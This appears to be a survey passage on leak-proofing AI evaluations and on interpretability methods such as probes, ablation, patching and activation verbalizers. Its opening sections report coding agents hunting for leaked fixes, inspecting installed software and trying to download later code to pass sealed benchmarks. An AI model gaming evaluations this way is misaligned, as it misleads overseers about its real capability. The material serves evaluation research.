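Some of these attempts may have been innocent. Gui counts inspecting the installed software as the most serious kind, but engineers do it too, and Gui accepts that it was reasonable on a task about a faulty build process. Opus 4.8 did nothing suspicious on any other task, although it had retrieved most of its successful fixes in Jain's open runs. The two studies differ in several ways, including that Gui's agents could read the files but not edit them.

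Gui argues that the models learned to search in training environments that leaked the answer. Zarov and colleagues recorded far higher rewards for sessions that fetched the fix, which shows how this could happen. But Gui did not compare models trained with and without leaks, so the explanation remains a hypothesis. A failed search does not invalidate the test score, but it does show that the agent would probably use any leak in the seal.

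### What sealing can take away

A seal can also remove information that an engineer would legitimately use, such as online documentation or earlier programmers' reasons for their changes. Gupta and colleagues kept the history up to the starting version of the code. In *AuraForge*, Wang and colleagues first hid only the changes that contained the reference code, but agents kept exploiting the rest of the history, so the team replaced all of it with a single entry. Jain also reduced the history to a single entry, so some of the drop in Jain's scores may reflect the loss of legitimate help.

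Sealing tasks that have no published fix gives a rough idea of how much legitimate help is lost. Ludwig, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *Shortcutting the Fix*, tested three open models with and without network access on SWE-bench Multilingual and on DeepSWE, a set of original programming tasks. Removing network access lowered scores by 9.4 to 12.7 points on Multilingual and by 1.5 to 4.4 points on DeepSWE. Part of the DeepSWE drop may come from losing shortcuts, because the judges found that shortcuts had contributed to a successful solution in 3% to 8% of the DeepSWE runs with network access.

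A sealed task must also remain solvable. When Dan and colleagues reviewed SWE-Bench Pro, they repaired 391 of its 731 tasks and discarded 89. Many of the faults made correct solutions fail. In one task, the hidden test expected the name "Sample", but agents that followed the instructions produced "Sample.app". Leaks had therefore been raising scores on the original benchmark while faulty tests lowered them. At least one system solved each of the remaining 642 tasks under the strict seal, and Opus 5 solved 99.4% of them, so the seal is unlikely to be the cause of a failure on the new version.

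### Forecasts made after the event

Testing forecasts of future events can take years, so researchers often ask a model about past events and limit its searches to pages from before a cutoff date. In *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) checked whether the date filters of two search engines work. They collected about 100 pages for each of 393 questions with known outcomes, setting the cutoff at the date the question opened. With Google's filter, 71% of the questions had at least one page with major information from after the cutoff, and 41% had a page that gave the answer. With DuckDuckGo's, the figures were 81% and 55%.

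Website owners update old pages, and the stated date of the last update can be wrong. An old article may also have a box of recent headlines beside it. For a question about whether North Korea would launch another long-range missile before 2024, the filter returned a 2016 article with a headline beside it about a December 2023 launch. A page can also reveal the answer by not mentioning an event. A timeline of conflict between the United States and Iran that ran to 2025 mentioned no war, which settled a question about whether there would be one by 2024.

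El Lahib and colleagues then measured how such leaks affected a model's forecasts of 93 yes-or-no events. They used the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. The model scored 0.244 with no pages, 0.242 with pages free of later information, and 0.108 with pages that gave or strongly hinted at the answer. The clean pages hardly helped, so nearly all the apparent benefit of searching came from leaks. The effect would be smaller across all questions, because the researchers chose only questions for which a page revealed the answer.

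They recommend searching a frozen copy of the web instead. This closes most of these channels, but if a present-day search engine ranks the frozen pages, their order can still reflect what people learned later.

The choice of questions can also leak answers, as *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) points out. Suppose a tester in 2026 uses only questions that already have an answer. A question about whether an event will happen before 2040 can qualify only if the event has already happened, so a model that knows how the tester chose the questions can safely say yes. The tester can avoid this by using only questions for which either answer could have been confirmed by now.

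### Answers the model remembers

Sealing cannot remove what a model learned in training, so a coding model may still remember a fix, or a forecasting model an outcome. The bugs in SWE-Bench Pro V2 are older than the models tested on it, and Dan and colleagues list memory as a limitation. Opus 5's score of 99.4% shows that it can produce the fixes without looking them up, but it may remember some of them. In one of Gui's runs, a model recalled the project's later code and tried to download it to check. Gui counts the recall itself as honest work, which is reasonable when studying how agents behave during a run, but not when studying whether they can solve new problems.

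Ludwig and colleagues used environments that contained no later history. To discourage the use of memory, they told the agent to work independently, without outside sources or remembered solutions. The scores below are for SWE-bench Multilingual.

| Model | Normal prompt, network open | Normal prompt, network closed | Told to work independently, network closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 80.6% | 71.2% | 73.1% |
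| GLM-5.3-Flash | 87.7% | 75.1% | 75.0% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 89.6% | 76.9% | 79.0% |

Three language models judged the transcripts. Under the normal prompt with the network closed, they found that a shortcut had contributed to a successful solution in 15% to 26% of runs, and memory was probably the main shortcut left. The instruction cut this to between 3% and 7% without lowering the scores. Perhaps the tested models didn't need their memories, or perhaps they kept using them without showing it. Unlike a download, which a transcript can reveal, remembered code may look just like code the model has worked out. On Qwen's runs, people agreed with the judges 82.3% of the time about whether a shortcut had succeeded.

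New tasks are a better check. On DeepSWE, the judges found attempted shortcuts in 55% to 89% of runs under the normal prompt, but shortcuts contributed to a solution in at most 8%. The agents searched as they did on older tasks, but there was much less to find.

*Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) compares a model's forecasts on questions settled before its training ended with its forecasts on questions settled afterwards. It adjusts for differences in difficulty using, for example, the forecasts people made at the time. If the model does much better on the earlier questions than their difficulty would predict, it is probably remembering outcomes. Questions about events that have not yet happened rule this out, but *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) notes that each question can no longer serve as a test once its outcome is known.

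Altering historical data can keep it useful for testing longer. In a cricket-betting task, Zarov and colleagues' model won 61.8% of its bets, while the market's odds implied 57.5%. They suspected that the model remembered the results, though skill could also explain the difference. In a simulation of disaster insurance, they shifted the details of historical storms so that the model could not recognise the season. The model could still use its general knowledge of storms, but it no longer benefited from remembering a particular year.

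## Cutting paths inside a network

Some cues cannot be removed from the input without spoiling the task. A tester can blank a camera image or swap a robot's instruction, but cannot delete a word's grammatical category and leave the rest of the sentence unchanged. To test whether a language model uses grammatical categories when it predicts words, the tester has to leave the input alone and close the channel inside the network.

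A network processes its input in a series of layers. In a transformer, the design behind most language models, each word or piece of a word has its own list of numbers, called *activations*, and every layer adds something to them through two kinds of component. *Attention heads* bring in information from other words, and *MLP blocks* transform the numbers for each word separately. A tester can read the activations, change them, or stop them from passing between words.

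### Why reading a property is not enough

A *probe* is a small model that learns to predict a property, such as a word's part of speech, from a network's activations. High accuracy doesn't prove that the network has worked out the property, because the probe may have learned to do so itself. If the activations reveal which word is present, a probe can memorise that "dog" is usually a noun.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measure how much a probe can memorise. They assign every word in the vocabulary a random tag from the 45 used in the real task, so "dog" might get tag 17 wherever it occurs. The network was not trained on these tags, so a probe can only learn them by memorising the tag for each word. *Selectivity* is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on this *control task*. The figures below are for probes of the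 first layer of ELMo, a 2018 language model.

| Probe | Part of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

Accuracy on the real task hardly differs, so it doesn't show that the largest probe does almost as well on random tags. Selectivity can also change which layer looks better. A linear probe is slightly less accurate on ELMo's second layer than on its first (96.6% against 97.2%) but more selective (31.4 against 26.0), perhaps because the word is easier to identify from the first layer.

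A control for a probe has to account for the shortcut the probe could use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes probes that predict whether copying an activation from a model's step-by-step reasoning will recover the right answer. Activations from early in the reasoning work more often, so a probe could do well by recognising position alone. One control therefore shuffles the labels only among activations from the same position. The paper measures accuracy by AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a random success above a random failure, where guessing gives 0.5. All 50 probes beat this control, by an average of 0.284 in one model and 0.263 in the other.

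Control tasks have critics. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a probe that scored 74.48% on random tags, only 19.80 points below its score on real ones. It would rank worst in the comparison by selectivity, but it ranked best on another test in the same paper. The paper questions the assumption that activations contain nothing relevant to a random tag. Activations contain the word's identity, which alone determines the tag, so a high control score may partly reflect the activations and not only the probe's capacity to memorise.

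Even a perfectly selective probe shows only that the information is present in the network. In the robots that Jiang and colleagues tested, a probe could identify the object named in the instruction, but the robots usually reached for a different one.

### Erasing a property

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, remove the property and see whether the network's behavior changes. They train a linear classifier to predict the property from the activations *h*. The classifier's weights pick out certain directions in the space of activations, and multiplying by a projection matrix *P* removes whatever lies along them:

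*h′ = Ph*

Removing a single direction *w* of length 1 from *h* gives *h′ = h − (w·h)w*. If *h* is (3, 4) and *w* is (1, 0), then *h′* is (0, 4). Other directions may still carry the property, so researchers train a new classifier on what remains, remove its directions too, and repeat until a classifier does no better than the majority baseline. The rest of the network then works from *h′*.

Removing hundreds of directions from a model's activations does damage regardless of what those directions contain, so Elazar and colleagues also removed the same number of random directions for comparison. They tested BERT, a language model whose activations have 768 dimensions, and measured how often it still predicted the right word.

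| Property | Probe accuracy (majority baseline) | Directions removed | Word accuracy before | After random removal | After removing the property |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phrase start | 85.12% (59.25%) | 36 | 94.00% | 93.75% | 94.21% |
| Named entities | 93.53% (86.09%) | 133 | 94.00% | 92.56% | 83.14% |
| Part of speech, 12 classes | 92.34% (31.76%) | 264 | 94.12% | 89.65% | 61.92% |
| Part of speech, 45 classes | 89.50% (13.22%) | 585 | 94.12% | 56.47% | 12.31% |
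| Dependency labels | 76.00% (11.44%) | 738 | 94.12% | 12.31% | 7.05% |

The 12-class result is good evidence that BERT uses the property, because removing it lowers accuracy by 32 points, while random removal lowers accuracy by less than 5. A probe detects phrase starts well, but removing that information does no harm, so this part of BERT doesn't seem to depend on it. An earlier layer may already have used it.

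Dependency labels give a word's role in the sentence, such as subject or object. Elazar and colleagues conclude that BERT uses them too, but the evidence is weak. The procedure removed 738 of the 768 dimensions and accuracy fell by 87 points, but removing that many dimensions at random would have lowered it by 82. The researchers also gave the network the correct labels back and retrained its output stage. Accuracy recovered fully for the 12 parts of speech, but only to 73.78% for dependency labels, so the procedure had evidently removed other information as well.

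BERT scores as high as 94% here because it can see the word it has to predict. When the word is hidden, accuracy is about 57% before anything is removed. Removing information about the 12 parts of speech lowers it to 33.28%, while removing random directions lowers it only to 54.55%. Removing information about phrase starts lowers accuracy by 0.8 points, though it has no effect when the word is visible. So whether a network uses a property can depend on which task it is doing.

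Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing*, asked language models factual questions and objected to the correct answers. Sometimes a model switched to a wrong answer, and sometimes it kept the correct one. For each question that produced both outcomes, Aamir and Bin Adil took the difference between the model's activations in the two cases, then averaged these differences into one direction. They removed that direction throughout the network and repeated the test on new questions.

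| Model | AUROC of the direction | Change in wrong reversals (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.632 | −2.1 points (−5.9 to +2.1) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.710 | +1.4 points (−2.0 to +4.8) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.778 | −4.8 points (−8.3 to −1.2) |

In the 1.5B model, the direction predicted reversals better than it did with shuffled labels, yet removing it had no detectable effect. Aamir and Bin Adil suggest that how well a direction predicts a behavior indicates whether the model uses it. Three models are too few to establish that, and the intervals for the two Qwen models overlap.

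As a positive control, the same procedure found a direction marking whether the user had objected at all, with an AUROC of 1.000 in every model. The paper's negative control for the removal is the 1.5B model, where removing a weak direction had no effect. Removing a random direction from the 7B model would have been a closer comparison.

### What to put in place of a component

Testers can also disable a whole component, such as an attention head. As with inputs, they have to replace its output with something. *Zero ablation* uses zeros, *mean ablation* uses the component's average output, and *resample ablation* uses its output on a different input. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) adds a fourth choice, the constant that reduces the network's performance least.

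The choice can reverse the conclusion. Suppose a network sorts pictures of cats and dogs, 80% of which are cats. One component outputs 12 for a cat and 8 for a dog. The rest of the network outputs +1 for a cat and −1 for a dog. The network adds the two outputs, subtracts 10, and answers "cat" if the result is above zero. The result is +3 for cats and −3 for dogs, so the network is always right.

| Replacement | Value | Cats right | Dogs right | Overall |
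|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 0% | 100% | 20% |
| Mean | 11.2 | 100% | 0% | 80% |
| Resampled | 12 or 8, from a random picture | 80% | 20% | 68% |
| Optimal | A constant between 9 and 11 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The component looks indispensable under zero ablation but dispensable under optimal ablation. The rest of the network is adapted to a value of around 10, so setting the component to zero removes that offset along with the information. The mean is also slightly off, because most of the pictures are cats. Resampling uses only realistic values, but 32% of the time the value comes from the wrong animal, which removes the correct information and also adds a signal that conflicts with the rest of the network. Optimal ablation is the fairest test of whether the rest of the network can work without the component. It doesn't measure how much the intact network relies on the component,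 which here supplies two thirds of the margin on every picture.

*Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) reports that a model cut down to the parts it needed for one task had to keep more of them when the other parts were replaced with zeros than when they were replaced with averages. This is probably because zeros push later components outside the range they normally work in.

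### Cutting one path and leaving the rest

Blocking attention between particular words is more precise than disabling a component, which stops everything the component does. Khan, P and Shaik (2026) show this in *Deneb-Vritra* with Laya, a model that picks one of several options for a text. Each option has a short name and a description, such as "billing" and a sentence saying which messages belong there. Laya is supposed to choose based on the description. When Khan and colleagues moved each name to another option's description, their fine-tuned version of Laya followed the name on 58.8% of 951 questions and the description on 33.1%.

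Laya puts a marker in front of each option and reads the option's score from the marker's activations. On a sample of 320 questions, Khan and colleagues blocked the markers from attending to different parts of the input in layers 14 to 17 of 28.

| Markers blocked from | Follows the moved name | Accuracy with original names |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 66.9% | 90.3% |
| Their own option's name | 16.2% | 90.0% |
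| Their own option's description | 86.2% | 88.4% |
| The question | 66.6% | 90.9% |
| The text | 67.5% | 90.3% |

The last two rows are controls, which show that blocking attention in these layers doesn't disturb the model in general. Khan and colleagues also set aside two sets of options while choosing where to cut, and on those the shortcut fell from 75.0% to 19.4%.

With the original names in place, the network can answer most questions from either the names or the descriptions. On all 951 questions, accuracy was 86.4% with both available, 83.8% with the descriptions deleted, and 86.3% with the path to the names blocked in every layer. Doing both reduced accuracy to 12.7%.

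Changing the input alone could have revealed most of this. The internal cut was more useful on another version of Laya, which Khan and colleagues had trained partly on moved names so that it would learn to use the descriptions. This version followed the moved name on only 11.2% of the sample, but the rate rose to 55.9% when they blocked its path to the descriptions in the same four layers. The model still used the names, but the descriptions outweighed them, so a tester who saw only the first rate might have wrongly concluded that training had removed the shortcut.

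A probe would not have revealed the difference between the two versions, because it could identify the name from the marker's activations equally well in both, to within 0.1 points at every layer. Attention weights were also uninformative. Across the 448 heads, how strongly a head attended to the names had no correlation with the effect of disabling it.

Khan and colleagues also tried erasing a single probe direction associated with the correct name. The shortcut rate stayed at 75.0%, but the edit changed the difference between the competing options' scores by only 0.11 on average. Removing a random direction changed it by 0.20, and the difference itself had a standard deviation of 18. The edit was therefore too weak to test whether the model uses this information, and they rightly draw no conclusion from it. Without the random comparison, the unchanged shortcut rate could easily have been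 mistaken for evidence that the model doesn't use it.

### Necessity and sufficiency

Ablation tests whether a part is *necessary*, meaning that the behavior fails without it. A part is *sufficient* if it can produce the behavior by itself when the other candidates have been corrupted. A part can have one property without the other. If two heads each carry the whole answer, either is sufficient, so neither is necessary. Two heads that each carry half of a code are both necessary, but neither is sufficient.

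*Activation patching* tests sufficiency. The tester runs the network on a clean input and on a corrupted one, then copies one part's activations from the clean run into the corrupted run. The measure is how much of the lost performance comes back:

restoration = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

If the right option leads by 6 points in the clean run, trails by 2 in the corrupted run, and leads by 4 after the patch, restoration is (4 + 2) / (6 + 2) = 0.75.

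Khan and colleagues used the original names as the clean input and the moved names as the corrupted one. The results are for the options they had set aside.

| Activations copied | Layer 8 | Layer 12 | Layer 16 | Layer 20 | Layer 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.66 | 0.21 | 0.00 |
| Markers | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.70 | 0.96 | 1.00 |

Restoring the names worked until about layer 15, and restoring the markers worked from layer 16. So information about the names reaches the markers in the middle of the network, and after that the activations at the names no longer matter. Copying the descriptions, the question or the text restored almost nothing at any layer. The patching results match those from blocking paths, which is reassuring because the two methods disturb the network in different ways. They also contradict the researchers' written prediction that the model would read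 the names in the first third of its layers.

Here, "sufficient" means that the markers restore the answer in a run that still has the text, the question and the descriptions. They would not restore it alone.

### When other parts make up the loss

*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) reported that when one attention layer of a language model was disabled, another layer compensated. This happened even in models trained without dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training and so might teach it to work without them. Disabling parts one at a time could therefore understate their importance, as with redundant inputs.

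*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) offers a different explanation for apparent repair. In the intact network, some later parts counteract what an earlier part contributes, so removing the earlier part also removes their opposing effect. Suppose a head adds 5 points to the right answer's score and a later component responds by subtracting 2. Without the head, both effects disappear and the score falls by 3. An observer who expected a fall of 5 would wrongly conclude that something had repaired 2 points of the damage.

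If the network has a real backup, ablating the head alone hides another part that can do the same job. If the loss of opposition explains the result, the fall of 3 correctly measures the head's net effect.

Removing parts of a network together can reveal backups. GPT-2 small, an early language model with 144 attention heads, can complete sentences such as "Bilbo and Frodo spoke before Bilbo gave Sting to" with the right name. Three heads are mainly responsible for this, and earlier research had identified eight backups. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) compares two ways of finding those eight. Ranking the heads by the damage from removing each one alone separates the backups from the other heads with an AUC of 0.60, not much better than the 0.5 from guessing. Ranking them by how much more each one matters once the three main heads are removed gives an AUC of 0.94.

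The main difficulty with joint removal is that taking out many parts damages any network. Khan and colleagues had this problem with Laya, where no single head accounted for more than 8.8 points of the shortcut. They ranked the heads by their effect on one group of questions, then removed the top ones together on another group and compared the results with those from removing random sets of the same size.

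| Heads removed | Follows the name: top-ranked | Follows the name: random | Accuracy with original names: top-ranked | Accuracy with original names: random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 66.9% | 73.6% | 87.5% | 90.2% |
| 40 | 40.6% | 70.0% | 74.7% | 89.0% |
| 80 | 29.4% | 66.8% | 41.9% | 85.2% |

With no heads removed, the model followed the name 75.0% of the time and got 90.3% right with the original names. Comparison with the random sets shows that the top-ranked heads carry the shortcut. But those heads also have other functions, so removing enough of them to weaken the shortcut greatly reduces performance on the task. Blocking the path to the names had removed more of the shortcut while barely affecting performance.

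Safaai, Landau and colleagues (2026) measured replaceability directly in *Task Relevance Is Not Local Replaceability*. They used image classifiers, whose layers consist of many filters. Each filter produces a map of where some pattern occurs. They removed 2,720 of these maps one at a time. Where the removal did more than trivial damage, they rebuilt the missing map from the eight most useful others in the same layer. This helped in 84.3% of cases and undid a median of 68.7% of the damage.

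Recovery correlated more strongly with how well the other maps could reconstruct the missing one (0.42) than with the missing map's relevance to the task (0.23). A map can therefore be highly informative about the answer and still be easy to replace. The researchers did the reconstruction themselves, so their result shows that much of the information was available elsewhere in the layer, but not that the network would have used it without help.

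### Whether the damage is specific to the task

A *circuit* is a small set of components that researchers identify as responsible for a behavior. Researchers usually check a circuit by comparing the effect of removing it with the effect of removing a random set of components, but a circuit can pass this check and still not be very specific to the task. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, tested circuits for six tasks, including addition, logic and science questions, in five language models. For each example, they estimated how much every component mattered and kept the top 10%. A task's circuit was the set of components kept in at least half the examples.

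They calculated necessity as the extra damage from removing the circuit compared with a random set of the same size and mix of components:

necessity = (accuracy without the random set − accuracy without the circuit) / normal accuracy

If a model scores 90% normally, 80% without the random set and 30% without the circuit, necessity is (80 − 30)/90, or about 0.56. The average in the experiment was also about 0.56, so the circuits clearly mattered.

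Li and Subramani then removed the circuits for the other five tasks. On average, removing a task's own circuit reduced performance on that task by only 0.7 points more than removing another task's circuit. The circuits for different tasks shared many components, even when the tasks were unrelated. In Llama-3.2-3B, all six circuits shared 17 components, 14 of them MLP blocks. Addition was a partial exception. When circuits were limited to components selected in every example, removing only the parts that addition did not share with another task took away 95% of accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks.

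Circuits made of individual neurons, the units inside MLP blocks, were much more specific, with a gap of 29.4 points, but they varied from one example to the next. The task's neuron circuit covered a median of 3.9% of the neurons that mattered on a given example, compared with 88.6% for circuits made of whole components. The neuron circuits therefore leave out most of what happens on any single question, while the component circuits mostly describe the model's general machinery.

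These conclusions didn't depend on the replacement value. With averages instead of zeros, the gap for whole components was 1.6 points rather than 0.7, and the accuracy drops under the two replacements correlated at 0.97. The method for estimating importance made a much bigger difference. The circuits that two standard methods produced for the same task overlapped less than the circuits that one method produced for two different tasks.

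A random set is therefore not a sufficient control for a test of competence. If disabling a supposed arithmetic circuit ruins a model's arithmetic, the tester still has to show that unrelated abilities survive.

### Cues that have already spread

The depth of the cut matters as much as its location. Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, studied image classifiers that use a cue such as the background behind a bird. They made a second version of each picture without the cue and ran the network on both. Then, one layer at a time, they replaced the activations at the cue's location with those from the cue-free picture and measured how much of the cue's effect on the answer disappeared. A value of 1 means the replacement worked as well as removing the cue from the picture, and 0 means it made no difference.

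The replacement usually worked in early layers. In 86% to 93% of cases, depending on the network and the pictures, it stopped working in later layers and did not recover. The median stopping point was 57% to 66% of the way through the network. By then, the cue's influence had spread to activations elsewhere in the picture, just as Laya's markers had picked up the names by layer 16.

A tester who disabled the background's activations only in a late layer would see almost no effect and might conclude that the classifier ignores backgrounds. That conclusion would be wrong, because Wang and Lu included only cues that they already knew affected the answer. The depth after which the cut has little effect also varied considerably from picture to picture, so the tester has to repeat the cut at many depths.

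## Testing tools and models said to read internal states

Interpretability researchers have built *verbalizers*, language models that receive another model's internal activations and answer questions about them in plain language. Suppose the model under study, the *target*, is given the text "My name is Alice", and the verbalizer, asked where Alice comes from, answers "Canada". Researchers need to test whether this answer comes from what the target has learned about Alice. The verbalizer may instead have worked out from the activations that the text mentioned Alice, then answered from its own knowledge.

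The target's input text and the verbalizer's own knowledge are therefore side channels. The text is hard to withhold because the activations also encode it. A useful tool has to provide *privileged information*, which someone can get by inspecting the target's internal states but not by reading its input or prompting it.

### Giving the text instead of the activations

In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026) tested two kinds of verbalizer. One was trained to answer questions about activations and received the activations for every word of the input. The other, *Patchscopes*, inserts the activations for a single word into a model without that training. The questions covered six kinds of fact. For example, the target model was given a text mentioning the United States, and the verbalizer had to name the dollar as the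 country's currency.

As a baseline, the researchers gave an ordinary copy of the same model the text and the question, but no activations. The table shows the average share of correct answers.

| Model | Trained verbalizer | Patchscopes | Text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 0.64 | 0.38 | 0.64 |
| Ministral | 0.61 | 0.27 | 0.68 |

Neither method beat the baseline on average, but this is weak evidence against the verbalizers. The target and the baseline are copies of the same model, with the same stored facts, so even a tool that read those facts perfectly from the target might do no better than the baseline. The test can't distinguish such a tool from one that only recovers the text.

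The trained verbalizer beat the baseline on athletes' sports (0.84 against 0.76) and positions (0.66 against 0.59) with Llama 3. The scoring may explain this, because it counted only answers that appeared within the first 20 tokens, which penalizes a wordy model.

The verbalizers never saw the text, so the text can explain their scores only if they could recover it from the activations. To check, Li and colleagues trained another model to reconstruct the input from one layer's activations, then gave the reconstructions and the questions to an ordinary Llama 3. When the reconstructions were based on activations for every word, Llama 3 also averaged 0.64.

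With activations for a single word, the best reconstructions averaged about 0.3, somewhat below Patchscopes. But Patchscopes gets one try for each layer of the verbalizer and counts as right if any try contains the answer. With a single try, Patchscopes averaged about 0.1. So the text is enough to explain most of these scores, although the experiment doesn't show that the verbalizers work this way.

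### Facts that only one model knows

The other side channel is the verbalizer's own knowledge. Li and colleagues invented people with six attributes, including home country and favorite food, and fine-tuned Llama 3 on their biographies. In the first version, the attributes suited the names. The trained verbalizer identified the right country 72% of the time, but a model that had never seen the biographies was right 36% of the time from the name alone.

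The researchers then shuffled the attributes among the people, and the verbalizer's score on countries fell to 3%. Across the test, its answers matched the original attributes better than the shuffled ones the target had learned. In this cue conflict, the verbalizer mostly relied on its own associations.

In a third version, both the people and their attributes were made up, so a model could know them only from training. Li and colleagues varied which of the two models was trained on them. The scores below are averages over the six attributes.

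| Target knows the facts | Verbalizer knows the facts | Trained verbalizer | Patchscopes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Yes | Yes | 0.24 | 0.35 |
| No | Yes | 0.27 | 0.37 |

The third row shows that the verbalizers did just as well when the target contained no relevant information for them to read, a case in which a faithful reader would have scored zero. They were evidently answering from their own knowledge, even though the second row alone might look like modest success.

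The first row is harder to interpret. The verbalizer could score only by producing invented names it had never seen. The activations may also have contained little to read. In the condition where both models knew the facts, a probe trained directly on the target's activations averaged only 0.25, with up to ten possible answers for each attribute. Li and colleagues also tested only models with about 8 billion parameters.

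In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) got better results from verbalizers trained on about a million examples of more varied tasks. They rebuilt the shuffled test with 100 invented people whose biographies the oracles had never seen and whose names gave no clue to their shuffled attributes. The oracles for three open models were right about 14% of the time, compared with about 5% for untrained models. An oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35%, although more narrowly trained ones did about as well. The gain over untrained models is evidence that a verbalizer can read something the target learned, but these oracles are wrong most of the time and rarely express uncertainty.

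### Same text, different internal states

A tester can also close both side channels at once by keeping the text and the verbalizer the same and changing only the target. Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*, did this with models fine-tuned to hint at a secret word without saying it. They tested twelve targets, one for each pairing of four base models with the words "moon", "ship" and "snow". The prompts asked for the secret but contained none of the three words.

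Where the text was identical, the verbalizer named the target's own word at 12% to 25% of positions, and another target's word at no more than 2.8%. Nobody had trained the verbalizer on the fine-tuned copies. Since the text and the verbalizer were the same for all targets with the same base model, the difference in its answers had to come from the activations. But a secret that a model has been specially trained to keep may be unusually easy to read.

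A subtler difference was much harder to detect. *current activation oracles are hard to use*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes 25 pairs of problems in which one version lacked a necessary fact. For instance, one version gave a swimming pool's length and width, and the other gave only its area. The experimenters collected 54 neutral phrases, such as "That means we only need to", that occurred in the model's reasoning on both versions, and gave an activation oracle the activations for each phrase from both versions.

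The oracle gave the same classification in 53 of the 54 cases. It never identified the missing fact, and when nothing was missing, it still reported missing information 59% of the time. Without a positive control, such as a probe that succeeds on the same activations, its failure could mean either that the oracle missed the information or that the activations didn't contain it.

Another experiment in the post compares the oracle with a probe. Both were used to detect whether a user's stated preference had swayed the model's answer, although the model's reasoning never mentioned that preference. The oracle's AUROC was 0.60 and the probe's was 0.77. The probe's figure is probably too high, because the experimenters tested it on its training examples.

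Removing the activations is a simple way to check whether the oracle's answers come from its own training. On topics censored in China, such as Tiananmen and Falun Gong, the oracle sometimes revealed more without the activations than with them. It was a fine-tuned copy of Qwen, the model under study, and had already learned the facts. The conference version, *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, recommends running this check routinely, along with using tasks that the oracle cannot solve by recovering nearby text.

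Torrielli and colleagues' verbalizers were part of *natural language autoencoders*, in which one model writes a short description of an activation and a second model tries to rebuild the activation from the description. Researchers train the two together, rewarding accurate reconstruction, and often use that accuracy to measure how faithful the descriptions are. But *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) points out that this training doesn't force each claim to be true. A description might state correctly that a text is about chess and add, wrongly, that the model being read plans to lose. The second model could rebuild most of the activation from the first claim alone.

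*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) contrasts this with a direct test of the claim, which is to change the state that a description refers to and watch how the model responds. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) used practical tasks, such as telling whether a hint had misled a model. Scores on every task improved early in training, but further training could lower some of them.

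### Asking a model about its own states

Introspection, in which a model reports on its own states, raises the same problem. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) re-examined experiments in which models learned from examples to predict labels computed from their own activations. In one experiment, the prompt contradicted a fact the model knew, for instance by giving Rome as the capital of France. The labels showed how strongly the model's activations favored the known fact or the false claim.

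Gemma 3 27B predicted these two sets of labels with 48% and 42% accuracy. Singh and colleagues trained a simple classifier on representations of just two names, such as "France" and "Rome", taken before the network had processed them. The classifier reached 57% and 50% accuracy. Gemma could therefore have made its predictions from the names, without access to its later states.

The researchers also tested labels computed from a probe that separates ethical from unethical acts. They retrained the probe on randomly assigned labels, so it picked out an arbitrary property of the activations that no longer matched the meaning of the text. A model with access to its own activations could in principle still have predicted that property, but the model's accuracy fell almost to the majority baseline.

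Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, closed the text channel by planting concepts directly in the activations. To represent a word such as "bread", Lindsey took the model's activations for "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average for other words. This gives a vector *v*, which the experimenter adds to the activations *h* while the model answers a question:

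*h′ = h + αv*

The number *α* sets the injection's strength. The prompt explains that a researcher may inject "thoughts" and asks whether the model detects one. Because the prompt is the same with and without an injection, it can't reveal which trials contain one.

The model's own answer is another side channel. In one trial, Claude Opus 4.1 denied detecting anything, wrote the word "amphitheaters" out of context, and then said that it did detect an injected thought. Lindsey counted a trial as a success only if the model reported the injection before mentioning the concept and then named the concept correctly.

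At the best layer and injection strength, Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials. None of the Claude models in public use gave a false alarm in 100 trials without an injection, which is consistent with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 3%. The injections might have made the model more likely to answer "yes" to anything, so Lindsey repeated them with unrelated questions whose normal answer was no, and the rate of "yes" answers didn't rise.

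### What the models detect

A correct report could reflect the ability to notice a disturbance, to recognize that it came from inside the network, or to identify the concept. Identifying the concept is the least convincing evidence of introspection, because injecting "bread" also makes a model more likely to write that word.

*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) repeated the experiment with 821 concepts on two large open models. The table gives each rate among coherent answers, at the layer where it was highest.

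| Model | Reported an injection | Named the right concept | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 53.9% | 13.9% | 0 of 30 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 31.7% | 12.9% | 0 of 50 |

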